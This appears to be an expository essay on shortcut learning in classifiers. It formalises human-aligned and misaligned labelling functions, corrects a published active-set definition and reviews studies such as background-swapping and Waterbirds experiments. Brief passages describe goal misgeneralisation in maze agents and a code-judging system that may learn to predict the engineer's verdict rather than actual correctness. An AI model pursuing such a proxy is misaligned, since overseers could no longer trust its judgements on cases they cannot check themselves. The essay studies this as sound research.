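# When human and model labelling functions rely on separable features

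## Two labelling functions that agree on the training data

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as photographs into cats and dogs. Developers usually find its rule by training rather than writing it by hand. They collect examples, label each one correctly, and run a procedure that searches for a rule that reproduces the labels. Often several rules do. If grass appears in every training photograph of a cow and in no others, a rule that detects grass gives the same labels as a rule that detects the animal, though only the rule that detects the animal matches what people mean by "cow". In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) use "shortcut" for a rule that does well on standard tests but fails when conditions change.

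*Toward Learning Human-aligned Cross-domain Robust Models by Countering Misaligned Features* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem using a model that has to tell triangles from circles. In the training data each shape has its own colour, so colour predicts the answer exactly as well as shape does. In the data the model is given later, colour and shape no longer correspond.

### The functions, the model and the two distributions

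An input x is a list of features. For these drawings, the list has two entries, shape and colour. (In a photograph, the entries are pixel values, and shape is a pattern across many of them rather than a single entry.) A labelling function returns a label for every possible input, including drawings that nobody has made yet. Here the label is 1 for "triangle" and 0 for "circle".

The human-aligned labelling function, f_h, is the one people apply or intend, and it defines the correct label of every input. In the example, it depends on shape. The misaligned labelling function, f_m, depends on colour instead, but it agrees with f_h on every input the training data can contain. The training examples come from the source distribution, P_s, and the inputs the model receives in later use come from the target distribution, P_t.

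The model, θ, is the classifier that training produces. Like f_h and f_m, it maps inputs to labels, but Wang and colleagues name it separately because training has to estimate it, whereas a labelling function is a property of the task or the data. So f_m is not the model. The colour function exists even if nobody trains anything on the drawings. A model may follow f_m, f_h or a mixture of the two, and what networks tend to do in practice is an empirical question.

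Wang and colleagues explicitly assume that an f_m exists for the source distribution. This assumption can fail, for example when the training data contain enough blue triangles and red circles that the colour function no longer agrees with f_h on that data. Anyone can check this by listing the four combinations of colour and shape, but nobody can make such a list for images with thousands of pixels. Wang and colleagues warn that even a well-curated dataset with no visible misaligned feature may contain one that models can use and people do not understand.

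Researchers have not agreed on a definition of shortcut features. In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) identify three existing approaches, which define a shortcut by its failure when the data change, its lack of a causal link to the label, or its fragility under small adversarial changes to the input. Li, Gai and Zhang themselves define a feature as a mapping from the input to as many distinct values as there are classes. For coloured digits, the colour feature is 0 for red and 1 for green, and the digit feature is 0 for digits below five and 1 for the rest. To determine whether one feature is a shortcut relative to another, they compare a particular model's errors on pairs of inputs where the two features conflict. The definition of f_m does not require a model, so it is a more convenient starting point for asking what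 the data alone allow.

### The numbers

Suppose the training set has 50 red triangles and 50 blue circles, and a later set of 100 drawings has 25 of each combination of colour and shape.

| Drawing | In training | Later | Shape function (f_h) | Colour function (f_m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red triangle | 50 | 25 | 1 | 1 |
| Blue circle | 50 | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| Blue triangle | 0 | 25 | 1 | 0 |
| Red circle | 0 | 25 | 0 | 1 |

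Both functions make no errors on the training set. On the later set, the shape function still makes none, but the colour function mislabels all 25 blue triangles and all 25 red circles. Its error rate there is one half, no better than random guessing.

Four functions fit the training data perfectly, because the data fix the label for two kinds of drawing and leave the other two free. Besides the shape and colour functions, one returns 1 only for red triangles and another returns 0 only for blue circles. Each of these last two mislabels 25 of the later 100 drawings. Minimising training error alone, the standard approach known as empirical risk minimisation, gives no basis for choosing among the four.

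### Why a held-out test set does not help

The usual safeguard, measuring accuracy on labelled examples kept out of training, cannot distinguish the two functions here because the held-out drawings come from the same source as the training drawings. They are also red triangles and blue circles, so the colour function labels all of them correctly.

The standard theory has the same limit. For a finite set of candidate functions and independent draws from a single distribution, the error on that distribution is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than the training error plus

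√((log|Θ| + log(1/δ)) / 2n),

where |Θ| is the number of candidates and n the number of examples. There are 16 possible functions on four kinds of drawing. With n = 100 and δ = 0.05 the extra term comes to about 0.17, and with n = 10,000 it falls to about 0.017. The guarantee holds for the colour function and gets tighter as the data grow. It is a guarantee about P_s, though, and the 50 per cent error is on P_t.

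Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) make the general point in *Diversify and Disambiguate* that any two functions whose error on the source distribution is below some small ε give nearly identical predictions on source data. Neither the training examples nor a held-out source sample can therefore separate them. In their example, a classifier is trained on cows on grass and camels on sand, and labelling one picture of a cow in the desert would settle whether the animal or the background counts. One labelled blue triangle would rule out the colour function in the same way. But the labelled example has to come from outside the training set, and someone has to think to ask for it. *Predicting is not Understanding*, a 2022 paper on the same ambiguity, adds that good performance on new data doesn't prove a model is reliable either, since it can do well there by accident.

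Learning a misaligned function differs from overfitting. A model that memorised the 100 training drawings and guessed on everything else would be overfitting, and a held-out set would reveal it. Geirhos and colleagues say that an overfitted rule works on the training data but fails on fresh data of the same sort, while a shortcut works on both and fails only when the data change systematically. In their toy task, stars always appear at the top right or bottom left of the picture and moons in the other two corners. The moons are also smaller, so a model can classify the pictures by shape, location or the number of white pixels. The last two are misaligned functions. Wang and colleagues make the same distinction, noting that misaligned features usually escape notice because they can hold in both the training and test sets.

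Real datasets can behave like the toy one. Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, audited a popular collection of about 45,000 real and fake news articles. The real ones all come from a single news agency, whose name appears in 99.2 per cent of them and in 0.04 per cent of the fakes. The two classes also share no topic labels, so the topic field is an exact f_m, and a classifier that sees only that field gets a perfect score. When Verma removed the topic field, the agency's name and the duplicate articles, the held-out F1 score (a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect) fell only from 0.99 to 0.98. On an independently built collection of political claims, the same kind of model was close to chance at ranking true and false statements. Some of that drop may come from the change of format, since the second collection holds short claims rather than whole articles. In a test on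 unfamiliar topics within the original corpus, the drop was much smaller for the simple linear models. It was larger for a fine-tuned language model, even though its validation score was 0.9995.

*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka, 2026) tests models that predict how often one optimisation algorithm will beat another on a given problem. Both algorithms use only the ranking of the values they compare, so stretching the values while keeping their order doesn't change the outcome. The paper could therefore rule out the possibility that the stretched problems were simply a harder test. A model trained on a full set of features explained 85 per cent of the variance (R²) on ordinary test problems and 23 per cent on stretched ones. A model limited to features that stretching cannot alter explained 45 per cent on both, so choosing by the ordinary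 test would have selected the model that did worse on stretched problems.

This can happen even if f_h and f_m don't agree perfectly on the training data. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, study the same structure in systems that learn to act. A mouse in a maze gets a reward for reaching the cheese, which is usually in the top-left corner, so "go to the corner" and "go to the cheese" mostly require the same moves. They prove that if layouts where the two goals require different moves make up no more than a share ε of training, then some policy that pursues the corner still comes within ε of the best possible training score. Similarly, if one red triangle in the training set were replaced with a blue one, the colour function would be wrong once in a hundred, and a procedure that requires only 99 per cent accuracy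 would still accept it.

### People decide which function is the right one

The same 100 training drawings, with the same labels, could instead be used for sorting by colour, with 1 meaning "red" and 0 meaning "blue". The colour function would then be f_h and the shape function f_m, and the shape function would be wrong half the time on the later set. Because the training data is identical for both jobs, no statistic computed from it could reveal which job was intended. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that, for any two functions, a human decides which one is f_h.

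The tie can remain even when the two features are not perfectly correlated, as Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) proved in *ZIN*. Their example has handwritten digits, 0 or 1, in red or green, from two environments mixed in equal parts. It gives two accounts of where the data came from. In the first, the label follows the digit's shape 75 per cent of the time, and the colour matches the label 80 per cent of the time in one environment and 90 per cent in the other, or 85 per cent overall. In the second, the label follows the colour 85 per cent of the time, and the shape matches the label 80 per cent of the time in one environment and 70 per cent in the other, or 75 per cent overall. Under either account, both features match the label in 63.75 per cent of cases (0.75 × 0.85), shape alone in 11.25, colour alone in 21.25 and neither in 3.75. Someone with only the pictures and labels therefore cannot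 tell which account is true, and a general theorem in the paper extends the result well beyond this example.

They also built both datasets, trained models on them, and tested the models on data where the unwanted feature matched the label only 10 per cent of the time. Ordinary training reached 14.5 per cent accuracy when the correct feature was shape and 80.1 per cent when it was colour. A method designed to discover the stable feature on its own reached 67.2 per cent for shape and 17.8 per cent for colour. Each method had a built-in bias that helped on one task and hurt on the other. A method that was given each example's environment did fairly well on both tasks (66.4 and 84.7 per cent), because it could compare environments and find which relationship stayed the same. But the environment labels are extra information, and someone still has to decide that the stable relationship is the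 one they want.

The "human" in f_h refers to what people intend, which can differ from the answers they would give. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that learns from an engineer's labels whether computer code is correct. If every label is right, "the code is correct" and "the engineer would call it correct" agree throughout training, but they differ on code whose bugs are too subtle for the engineer to find. The developers want the system to judge correctness, so correctness is f_h and the prediction of the engineer's verdict is f_m. The paper proves that a training method with no preference among systems that do equally well in training may produce one that predicts the verdict, even with flawless labels, but it doesn't establish how likely this is.

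Measuring how far a model depends on f_m therefore requires prior knowledge of either f_h or f_m, which Wang and colleagues call unavoidable by definition. This does not worry them much, because people who design such methods usually start with a particular unwanted feature in mind, such as the background of a photograph. That seems right for features somebody has already noticed, but it is less reassuring for a news corpus on which published work routinely reported near-perfect scores.

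Even with that knowledge, someone has to break the tie between the two labelling functions. This is easy for the triangles and circles, because repainting half the triangles blue and half the circles red changes neither the shapes nor the correct labels. The news articles are harder. Verma writes each article as a pair, its content and the marks of its publisher, as though the two were separable. The agency's name was easy to remove, but deleting the 1,000 most heavily weighted words after that still left an F1 score of 0.926. The publisher's style is present throughout the text, and a large enough deletion would start to remove what the article reports. When can someone change or remove the features behind f_m without disturbing the ones behind f_h, and what happens when that isn't possible?

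## What it means for a labelling function to use a feature

Whether someone can change the features behind f_m without disturbing those behind f_h depends on which features each function uses. For the triangles and circles, "uses" hardly seems to need a definition, since the shape function uses shape and the colour function uses colour. It is less obvious which features are used by the function that returns 1 only for red triangles. That function needs both features to label a red triangle, but either one is enough to label a blue circle.

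Wang and colleagues define, for each input, which features a function uses. Their active set, A(f, x), is "the minimum set of features that a labeling function requires" to map the input x to its label. The features in A(f_m, x) are the misaligned features of x.

### The printed formula

The formula they print for the active set is

The features that a labelling function f uses to label an input x are those whose values x shares with ẑ, where ẑ is the input in f's domain that has the fewest feature values in common with x but receives the same label. Formally, A(f, x) = {i : ẑᵢ = xᵢ}, where ẑ = argmin |{i : zᵢ = xᵢ}| over all z in dom(f) with f(z) = f(x).

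Here dom(f) is the set of inputs that f can label, i numbers the features, and the bars give the size of a set. From all the inputs with the same label as x, the formula selects the one that agrees with x on the fewest features. The features on which the two agree form the active set. For the shape function and a red triangle, the candidates are the red triangle and the blue triangle. The blue triangle agrees with the red one only on shape, so the active set is {shape}, as expected.

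If we write triangle and red as 1, and circle and blue as 0, with shape first, the function that picks out red triangles is the logical AND of the two features. At (1,1), no other input has label 1, so the formula gives both features, which is also right. The formula fails at (1,0), a blue triangle. The red circle, (0,1), also has label 0 and differs from the blue triangle in both features, so the formula gives the empty set, even though painting the blue triangle red would change its label.

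The formula also fails for exclusive or (XOR), which returns 1 when exactly one of two features is 1. It fails at (1,1) for the same reason, because (0,0) has the same label. It fails differently for a majority vote of three features. At x = (1,1,0), the inputs with the same label that differ most from x are (1,0,1) and (0,1,1), and each agrees with x on only one feature. So the formula gives one feature, say the first. But knowing that the first feature is 1 doesn't determine the label, since (1,0,0) has label 0.

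Wang and colleagues take inputs to be lists of real numbers, and the formula fails almost everywhere on such inputs. Suppose f returns 1 whenever the first number is above 0. An input that starts with 2 has the same label as one that starts with 3 and differs in every other entry, so the active set is empty. The active set is also empty whenever small changes to an input don't affect its label, because changing every entry slightly gives an input with the same label and no entries in common with the original. For example, making every pixel of a photograph one shade lighter or darker doesn't change whether people label it a cow, so the formula as printed implies that their labelling function uses no pixels.

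If either function's active set is empty, any requirement that f_h and f_m have no active feature in common holds automatically, even if both functions depend on the same thing. An empty active set also undermines the paper's main theorem, which bounds a model's error on the target distribution. The bound adds to the training error a term c(θ), the share of training examples that the model labels correctly but would mislabel after some change to the features in A(f_m, x). Suppose someone records the colour of each drawing as a number from 0 to 1 and counts anything above one half as red. The formula then gives the colour function an empty active set, so there are no features to change and c(θ) is zero. With a large training set, the bound puts the error of a model that follows colour close to zero, even though the model still mislabels half of the later drawings.

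### Requiring the label to hold for every completion

The formula goes wrong because it is satisfied by a single input with the right label. The definition in words is stricter, since a set of features that is enough to fix the label must fix it whatever the other features are. That suggests a repair:

The active set of f at x is the smallest set S of features such that every input that agrees with x on S has the same label as x.

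In symbols, f(z) = f(x) for every z in dom(f) with z_S = x_S. The full set of features always meets this condition, so a smallest set exists. The empty set meets it only if f gives every input the same label.

| Function | Input | Label | Printed formula | Repaired definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | (1,1) | 1 | {1} | {1} |
| AND | (1,1) | 1 | {1,2} | {1,2} |
| AND | (1,0) | 0 | empty | {2} |
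| AND | (0,0) | 0 | {1} or {2} | {1} or {2} |
| XOR | (1,1) | 0 | empty | {1,2} |
| Majority of three | (1,1,0) | 1 | {1} or {2} | {1,2} |
| First number above 0 | any | 0 or 1 | empty | {1} |

For XOR, fixing one feature at 1 does not determine the label, so determining it requires the values of both. For the majority vote, the two features that are 1 determine the label, whatever the value of the third.

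This is probably what Wang and colleagues meant. Their wording suggests it, as does the proof of the lemma behind their bound. In that proof, they replace f(z) with the label of x for every z that agrees with x on the active set. That step is valid only if the active set fixes the label for all such z, which is the repaired condition. They also remark that their set is conceptually the same as the "minimum sufficient explanation" of earlier work but mathematically different, and the error seems to have come from that difference.

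### Sufficient reasons and prime implicants

The earlier work explains the decisions of trained classifiers, but its definitions apply to any function from inputs to labels, including f_h and f_m. Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018), in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, borrowed a term from logic to define a prime-implicant explanation of a decision. This is a set of the input's feature values that guarantees the decision whatever values the other features take, and that would lose this guarantee if any value were dropped. Darwiche and Hirth (2020), in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, renamed these explanations sufficient reasons and proved that every decision has at least one.

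Shih and colleagues also defined a minimum-cardinality explanation, which is close to the printed formula. For an input with label 1, it switches as many 1s as possible to 0 while keeping the label at 1, so here too a single input that keeps the label is enough. They tried both definitions on a classifier that identifies the party of members of the US House of Representatives from 16 votes. One Republican had voted yes seven times. The classifier would still have called him a Republican if he had reversed four of those votes, so the explanation contains the other three. It takes at least nine votes to guarantee the label however he voted on the remaining issues. One of the two shortest such sets contains four yes votes and five no votes, so someone who thought the three-vote explanation listed every vote that mattered would miss most of them.

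Shih and colleagues proved that the two kinds of explanation match for monotone classifiers, in which switching a feature from 0 to 1 never switches the label from 1 to 0. The match is with the shortest prime-implicant explanations. This result doesn't make the printed formula correct, because AND and majority voting are both monotone. The formula also lets 0s become 1s, and in the majority example the label stays the same because the third feature switches from 0 to 1.

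Methods for large networks often give a weaker guarantee. *Explain Yourself, Briefly!* (Bassan, Eliav and Gur, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of sufficient reason. A baseline sufficient reason preserves the decision when the remaining features take one chosen set of values, such as a mask. A probabilistic sufficient reason preserves it with probability at least 1 − δ when the remaining features are drawn from some distribution. A robust sufficient reason preserves it for every possible value of the remaining features within a domain, as the repaired active set requires. When every feature has two values, the printed formula amounts to a baseline test whose baseline is x with every feature flipped.

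Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, use a baseline test, usually masking features with their average values. They point out that their method finds no subset for a decision that the average input would also get, so baselines can produce empty answers too.

*The Struggles and Subjectivity of Feature-Based Explanations* (Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2020) uses a small example to show how much the choice of test matters. A model scores a review 0.9 if it contains "very good", otherwise 0.7 if it contains "nice", and otherwise 0.6 if it contains "good". The review "The movie was good, it was actually nice" scores 0.7, and deleting every word except "nice" leaves the score unchanged. So "nice" is sufficient if the test deletes the other words, but not if it replaces them, because the replacements could include "very good" and raise the score to 0.9.

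Camburu and colleagues compare such subsets with Shapley values, which average a word's contribution over all combinations of the other words. In this review, "nice" gets 0.4 and "good" gets 0.3, even though "good" has no effect while "nice" is present. They regard both methods as correct answers to different questions and leave the choice to the user. Sufficiency is more useful for separating f_h from f_m, because we need to know whether a label stays the same after a change, and an average over combinations can't show that.

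### When several sets are enough

The repaired definition leaves a tie for AND at (0,0), where either zero alone makes the label 0. Wang and colleagues allow for ties and say that ties don't affect the main conclusion, as long as the same set appears on both sides of a comparison. But when sets tie, a reader can't infer that changing a feature in the active set would change the label. At (0,0), {1} qualifies as an active set, yet changing feature 1 leaves the label at 0.

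Even when the smallest set of features that guarantees the label is unique, changing a feature in it may not change the label. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) gives the example of "x₁, or both x₂ and x₃" at (1,1,1). The only smallest set is {1}, but {2,3} also guarantees the label, and neither feature can be dropped from it. Changing feature 1 therefore leaves the label the same, even though feature 1 is the entire active set.

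Darwiche and Hirth consider an imaginary college that admits applicants who have good grades and have also passed an exam, are male or come from a rich town. Sex and hometown are protected features, meaning that decisions shouldn't depend on them. Bob is a man from a rich town who has good grades but failed the exam. His admission has two sufficient reasons, grades with sex and grades with hometown. Changing either protected feature alone would make no difference, but changing both would get him rejected. Lisa also has good grades and comes from a rich town, but she passed the exam. One of her sufficient reasons, grades with hometown, includes a protected feature, but she would be admitted whatever her sex or hometown because her grades and exam result are enough on their own.

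Darwiche and Hirth proved that changes confined to a group of features can alter the label of x if and only if every sufficient reason for x contains a feature from that group. So if f_h has a sufficient reason for x that doesn't include colour, no repainting can change the correct label. This could be true even if its smallest active set contains colour, because a larger set without colour might also be enough to determine the label.

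Active sets also vary from input to input. Another of their imaginary colleges requires applicants to pass the exam and also to have good grades, work experience or a previous application. For Susan, a first-time applicant with good grades and no work experience, the active set is the exam and grades. For anyone who failed the exam, it is the exam alone. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) requires a globally sufficient set to be sufficient at every input, which for this college takes all four features. The per-input version seems better suited here because someone who edits a photograph needs to know what that photograph's label depends on.

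Finding the smallest set can be hard even with complete access to the function. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) proves that the task is fast for a perceptron, which compares one weighted sum with a threshold. For decision trees it is NP-complete, so nobody knows a fast general method, and computer scientists believe it is harder still for networks with several layers. Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues show in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) that interactions between features cause much of the difficulty. Networks that add up a separate contribution from each feature need only a linear number of checks, but if small groups of features can interact, the worst case is as hard as it is for general networks.

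Most methods that offer guarantees therefore start with all the features and drop them one at a time, as long as a checker can still guarantee the label. The result can depend on the order, as Refaeli and colleagues note. For "x₁, or both x₂ and x₃" at (1,1,1), dropping feature 1 first leads to {2,3}, while dropping feature 2 first leads to {1}. These methods cannot yet be run on f_h at all, because nobody has people's judgement of photographs in a form that a checker could use.

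### Which inputs are possible

The inputs covered by "every input that agrees with x" depend on which inputs are possible. *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints* (2021) uses constraints on the possible inputs to get shorter reasons. For example, if the only possible drawings were the red triangles and blue circles of the training set, colour would determine shape, and {colour} would be one of the smallest sets for the shape function. The two functions have different active sets only because blue triangles and red circles count as possible inputs.

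Wang and colleagues avoid this by defining both functions on the whole input space. For photographs, however, that space includes every arrangement of pixels, most of which look like static. Bassan and colleagues warn that splicing part of one input into another can produce an input unlike the classifier's training data, so its response may be misleading. Similarly, a person shown a cow's head in a field of static may have no settled view of the correct label, though f_h has to assign one.

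Restricting changes to a small neighbourhood of x, as Refaeli and colleagues do, avoids many of the strange cases. If the neighbourhood is so small that the label never changes within it, even the repaired active set is empty. This result is correct for changes of that size but may not hold for larger ones.

### Pixels, patches and concepts

The active set also depends on how we divide the input into features. If shape and colour are separate features, the shape function and the colour function have no active features in common. We could instead use a single feature, "kind", with the values red triangle, blue triangle, red circle and blue circle. Both functions would then have the active set {kind}, even though neither the functions nor the drawings have changed.

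For images, the readily available features are pixels. *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) computes minimum sufficient reasons for trees that recognise the handwritten digit 1 and marks the chosen pixels in red on the digits. Each marked picture describes only one image. For example, a function might take a strip of four pixels, each dark or light, and return 1 if two neighbouring pixels are dark. The active set is pixels 1 and 2 when the dark pair is on the left and pixels 3 and 4 when it is on the right, so two images can show the same shape without sharing an active pixel. If all four pixels are light, it takes two of them to rule out a dark pair, and three choices work (1 and 3, 2 and 3, or 2 and 4).

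Pixels also tie shape to colour. Two drawings agree on a pixel only if its value, including its colour, is exactly the same in both. A blue triangle in the same position as a red one has the same shape but disagrees with it on every pixel inside the outline. If the features are pixels, the shape function and the colour function may therefore rely on the same features, even though the triangle can be repainted without changing its shape.

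Larger groups of pixels are closer to how people describe images. Jin, Havaldar and colleagues (2024) argue in *The FIX Benchmark* that single pixels and single words are usually too fine to have a clear meaning. They worked with specialists in medicine, psychology and cosmology on features that the specialists find meaningful, such as the organs in a photograph of gallbladder surgery. Each feature is a group of pixels or words that differs from input to input. Where specialists had marked the groups by hand, Jin and colleagues scored a proposed group by dividing the number of pixels it shared with a marked group by the number in at least one of the two. Popular methods for forming groups automatically did poorly across the benchmark.

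A patch of this kind can separate a cow from the grass around it, because the two occupy different parts of the picture, but not a triangle's outline from its colour, which occupy the same part. Separating those requires treating concepts as features, where "shape" is the result of a calculation on the whole image. Li, Gai and Zhang's definition of a feature as a mapping from the input to a few values allows this, as does treating a feature as a direction in a network's internal activity.

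Changing the feature vocabulary can remove an overlap between active sets without altering either function. Suppose f_h returns x₁, f_m returns x₁ XOR x₂, and x₂ is always 0 in training, so the two functions agree there. The active set of f_h is {1} and that of f_m is {1,2}, so they share x₁. If we instead describe each input by x₁ and a new feature s = x₁ XOR x₂, f_m depends only on s and the overlap disappears. This description loses no information, since x₂ can be recovered from x₁ and s, and changing s while holding x₁ fixed is the same as flipping x₂.

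That re-description is useful because a person can flip x₂. Naming "publisher's style" as a feature of Verma's news articles helps much less, because the style is hard to change on its own.

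## Separability of features: the two functions use different parts of the input

A developer who doesn't want a model to recognise cows by the grass can replace the grass in the training photographs and keep the labels. The labels stay correct only if the replacement leaves alone whatever people use to recognise a cow. In an appendix on this technique, Wang and colleagues give two conditions and say that at least one of them has to hold. The stricter one, which they number A4-1, is separability of features:

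For every input x, A(f_h, x) ∩ A(f_m, x) = ∅.

Under this condition, the active sets of the two functions share no features on any input. Wang and colleagues give the example of a classifier for dogs and cats in which f_h uses the foreground and f_m uses the background. The other condition allows shared features but limits how far anyone may change them. They admit that both conditions look strong, but doubt that a general account of human-aligned models is possible without them. If neither held, a permitted change could replace a dog's body with a dolphin's, and even a person might not be confident that the picture still showed a dog.

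### Why the correct label doesn't change

The perturbation set of an input, Q(x), contains every version of x that someone can make by changing its misaligned features in permitted ways. Under separability of features every value is permitted, so

Q(x) = {z : zᵢ = xᵢ for every feature i outside A(f_m, x)}.

For the colour function and a red triangle, Q(x) contains the red triangle and the blue triangle.

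Any z in Q(x) agrees with x on every feature outside A(f_m, x). If the active sets are disjoint, all of A(f_h, x) lies outside A(f_m, x), so z agrees with x on all of A(f_h, x). By the repaired definition, every input that agrees with x on A(f_h, x) has the same human label as x. Therefore f_h(z) = f_h(x), and the old label is correct for every member of the perturbation set Q(x).

This last step needs the repaired definition. Suppose f_h is AND and f_m returns x₂. At (1,0), the printed formula gives an empty active set, which would satisfy the condition even though changing x₂ changes the correct label.

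The condition is slightly stronger than the proof requires. Any set of features that determines the human label and contains none of f_m's features is enough, even if it isn't the smallest.

The condition guarantees nothing about f_m, which may keep the same label throughout Q(x), as AND does at (0,0) when only one feature changes. If f_m labels a picture "duck" only when it shows both water and reeds, a test that added only water to pictures with neither would fail to detect a model that follows f_m. Varying the whole background is safer, and the same proof covers this larger change if f_h uses nothing in the background.

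### Agreement in training means missing combinations

The simplest way to satisfy the condition is for each function to use a separate block of features. An input then has the form x = (u, v), with f_h(x) = g(u) and f_m(x) = k(v). We assume that neither function is constant and that every u can occur with every v.

Then there is some u with g(u) = 1 and some v with k(v) = 0. The input (u, v) is possible, and the two functions disagree on it. The same argument gives an input on which f_h returns 0 and f_m returns 1. But f_m agrees with f_h on every input the source distribution can produce, so it never produces these two. Even a very large training set will therefore lack them, just as the drawings included no blue triangles or red circles.

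If g returns 1 for a share p of the values of u, and k returns 1 for a share q of the values of v, then the training data lack a share p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) of all combinations of u and v. For example, if there are ten animals and ten scenes, and each function returns 1 for half of its ten values, the training data lack 50 of the 100 pairings.

The two functions disagree on every missing combination and exactly one of them is right, so one correctly labelled example of such a combination is enough to identify it. Any number of extra cows on grass would not help, because both functions label them the same way. If one label in ten is wrong, independently of the others, the majority of five examples of missing combinations will still match the right function more than 99 per cent of the time.

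This calculation assumes that f_h and f_m are the only candidate functions. A neural network can represent many others, including one that labels all pictures by their scenery except for a few memorised ones.

### Independence, causes and linear separability

Separability of features depends on which inputs are possible and how the functions label them, whereas statistical independence depends on how often features occur together. Shape and colour have disjoint active sets even though they are perfectly correlated in the training drawings. In the block case, u and v have to be correlated in training. If they were independent, the two functions would disagree with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p), where p and q are now the probabilities that each function returns 1. This probability is zero only if every training example has the same label.

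Statistical independence of the labels doesn't imply separability. Let x₁ and x₂ be independent fair coin tosses, let f_h return x₁ and let f_m return x₁ XOR x₂. The labels are independent, but both functions use x₁.

Researchers often use the terms "core" and "spurious" features instead. Tanaka and colleagues define a spurious feature as one that, during training but not during later use, carries information about the label beyond what the core feature provides. By that definition, colour isn't spurious in the triangle example. Shape already determines the label, so colour adds no information even in training, although a model could still rely on it.

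A feature can also meet the causal definition of a shortcut, one of the three that Li and colleagues list, without being separable from the features people use. A photographer's watermark across a dog's face has no causal bearing on whether the animal is a dog, but it covers pixels that people use to recognise the dog.

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a core feature, which predicts the label better, from a shortcut, which is easier for a model to extract. One experiment made the two features separable by placing a circle and a square in random, non-overlapping positions in each image. The colour of each shape gave a clue to the label. When both clues were right 90 per cent of the time, ResNet-18, an image network, relied more on the circle the larger it was relative to the square. With the circle four times the size of the square,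 the network over-relied on it even when it was the worse clue. So we can't tell from separability alone which function a model will learn. Hermann and colleagues suggest that size may also explain why models use backgrounds at the expense of objects, which usually fill less of the picture.

Separability of features neither implies nor requires linear separability. Classes are linearly separable if comparing a weighted sum of the features with a threshold puts every input in the right class. If f_h is x₁ XOR x₂ and f_m is x₃, the active sets are disjoint, but f_h is not linearly separable. If f_h is x₁ AND x₂ and f_m is x₂, both functions are linearly separable, but their active sets share x₂.

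### The condition has to hold on every input

Checking a few inputs can be misleading. Let f_h be OR, which returns 1 if either feature is 1, and let f_m return x₂.

| Input | f_h | f_m | Active set of f_h | Active set of f_m | Disjoint? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1) | 1 | 1 | {1} or {2} | {2} | Yes, choosing {1} |
| (1,0) | 1 | 0 | {1} | {2} | Yes |
| (0,1) | 1 | 1 | {2} | {2} | No |
| (0,0) | 0 | 0 | {1,2} | {2} | No |

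The two functions disagree only at (1,0), so they agree on any training set that lacks it. Flipping x₂ at (1,1) doesn't affect the correct label, but flipping it at (0,1) changes the correct label from 1 to 0. A developer who flipped x₂ across the whole training set and kept the old labels would therefore mislabel every example that started at (0,1) or (0,0).

The proof applies to each input separately, so failure at (0,1) doesn't make it unsafe to change x₂ at (1,1). This helps if the developer can tell the two kinds of input apart.

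### Animals and scenery

Strictly speaking, the foreground and background example doesn't satisfy the condition if the features are pixels. If we fix the pixels of a small cow and let the rest of the picture take any value, a large cat could dominate the picture, and people might well label it "cat". The cow's pixels therefore don't guarantee the label, and f_h's active set has to include enough of the surroundings to rule out the cat.

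The example works better with two larger features, the animal and the scene. A scene can be a meadow or a beach, but it can't contain another animal. People then label the picture by its animal, and any animal can appear in any scene.

In *Noise or Signal* (2020), Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues ran the best-known experiment of this kind. They grouped part of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, into nine broad classes such as dog, bird, insect and vehicle, with 5,045 training and 450 test images per class. They used a standard algorithm to cut out the foreground objects and pasted them onto backgrounds from other photographs. They had to remove some backgrounds by hand because these still contained an animal of the same class, for instance when the annotators had marked only one of two dogs.

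In one set of test images, the new background came from a photograph of the same class, and in another, from a random class. Both sets have rough edges from cutting and pasting, so the difference in accuracy between them measures the effect of the background's class rather than the editing. A third set always used a background from the next class on the list. The table gives accuracy in per cent for one type of network, ResNet-50, after three kinds of training.

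| Test images | Trained on ordinary photographs | Trained on four times as many | Trained on random backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 86.0 | 96.3 | 73.2 |
| Same-class background | 73.8 | 89.9 | 71.3 |
| Random background | 53.6 | 75.6 | 71.5 |
| Next-class background | 48.8 | 71.2 | 71.1 |
| Background only | 40.5 | 43.6 | 14.6 |

With ordinary training, randomising the background lowered accuracy by 20 points, and the model was 40.5 per cent accurate from the background alone, compared with 11 per cent for guessing. Training on four times as much data reduced the drop to 14 points but also raised accuracy on backgrounds alone. Training on random backgrounds, which supplies the missing combinations, almost eliminated the drop, but that model did much worse on unaltered photographs, where the background is usually a helpful clue.

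Xiao and colleagues also tested other networks of the time. The gap was 13 to 22 points for those trained on the larger nine-class set and 6 to 14 points for those trained on all of ImageNet. The researchers couldn't fully explain why the ImageNet group did better. They also searched for misleading backgrounds for each object, and for 87.5 per cent of the objects they found at least one that made the model choose the background's class.

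### A few exceptions in the training data

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built the Waterbirds dataset, which keeps a few of the otherwise missing combinations. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto pictures of oceans, lakes and forests. In the training set, 95 per cent of the waterbirds are on water and 95 per cent of the landbirds are on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on water and on land.

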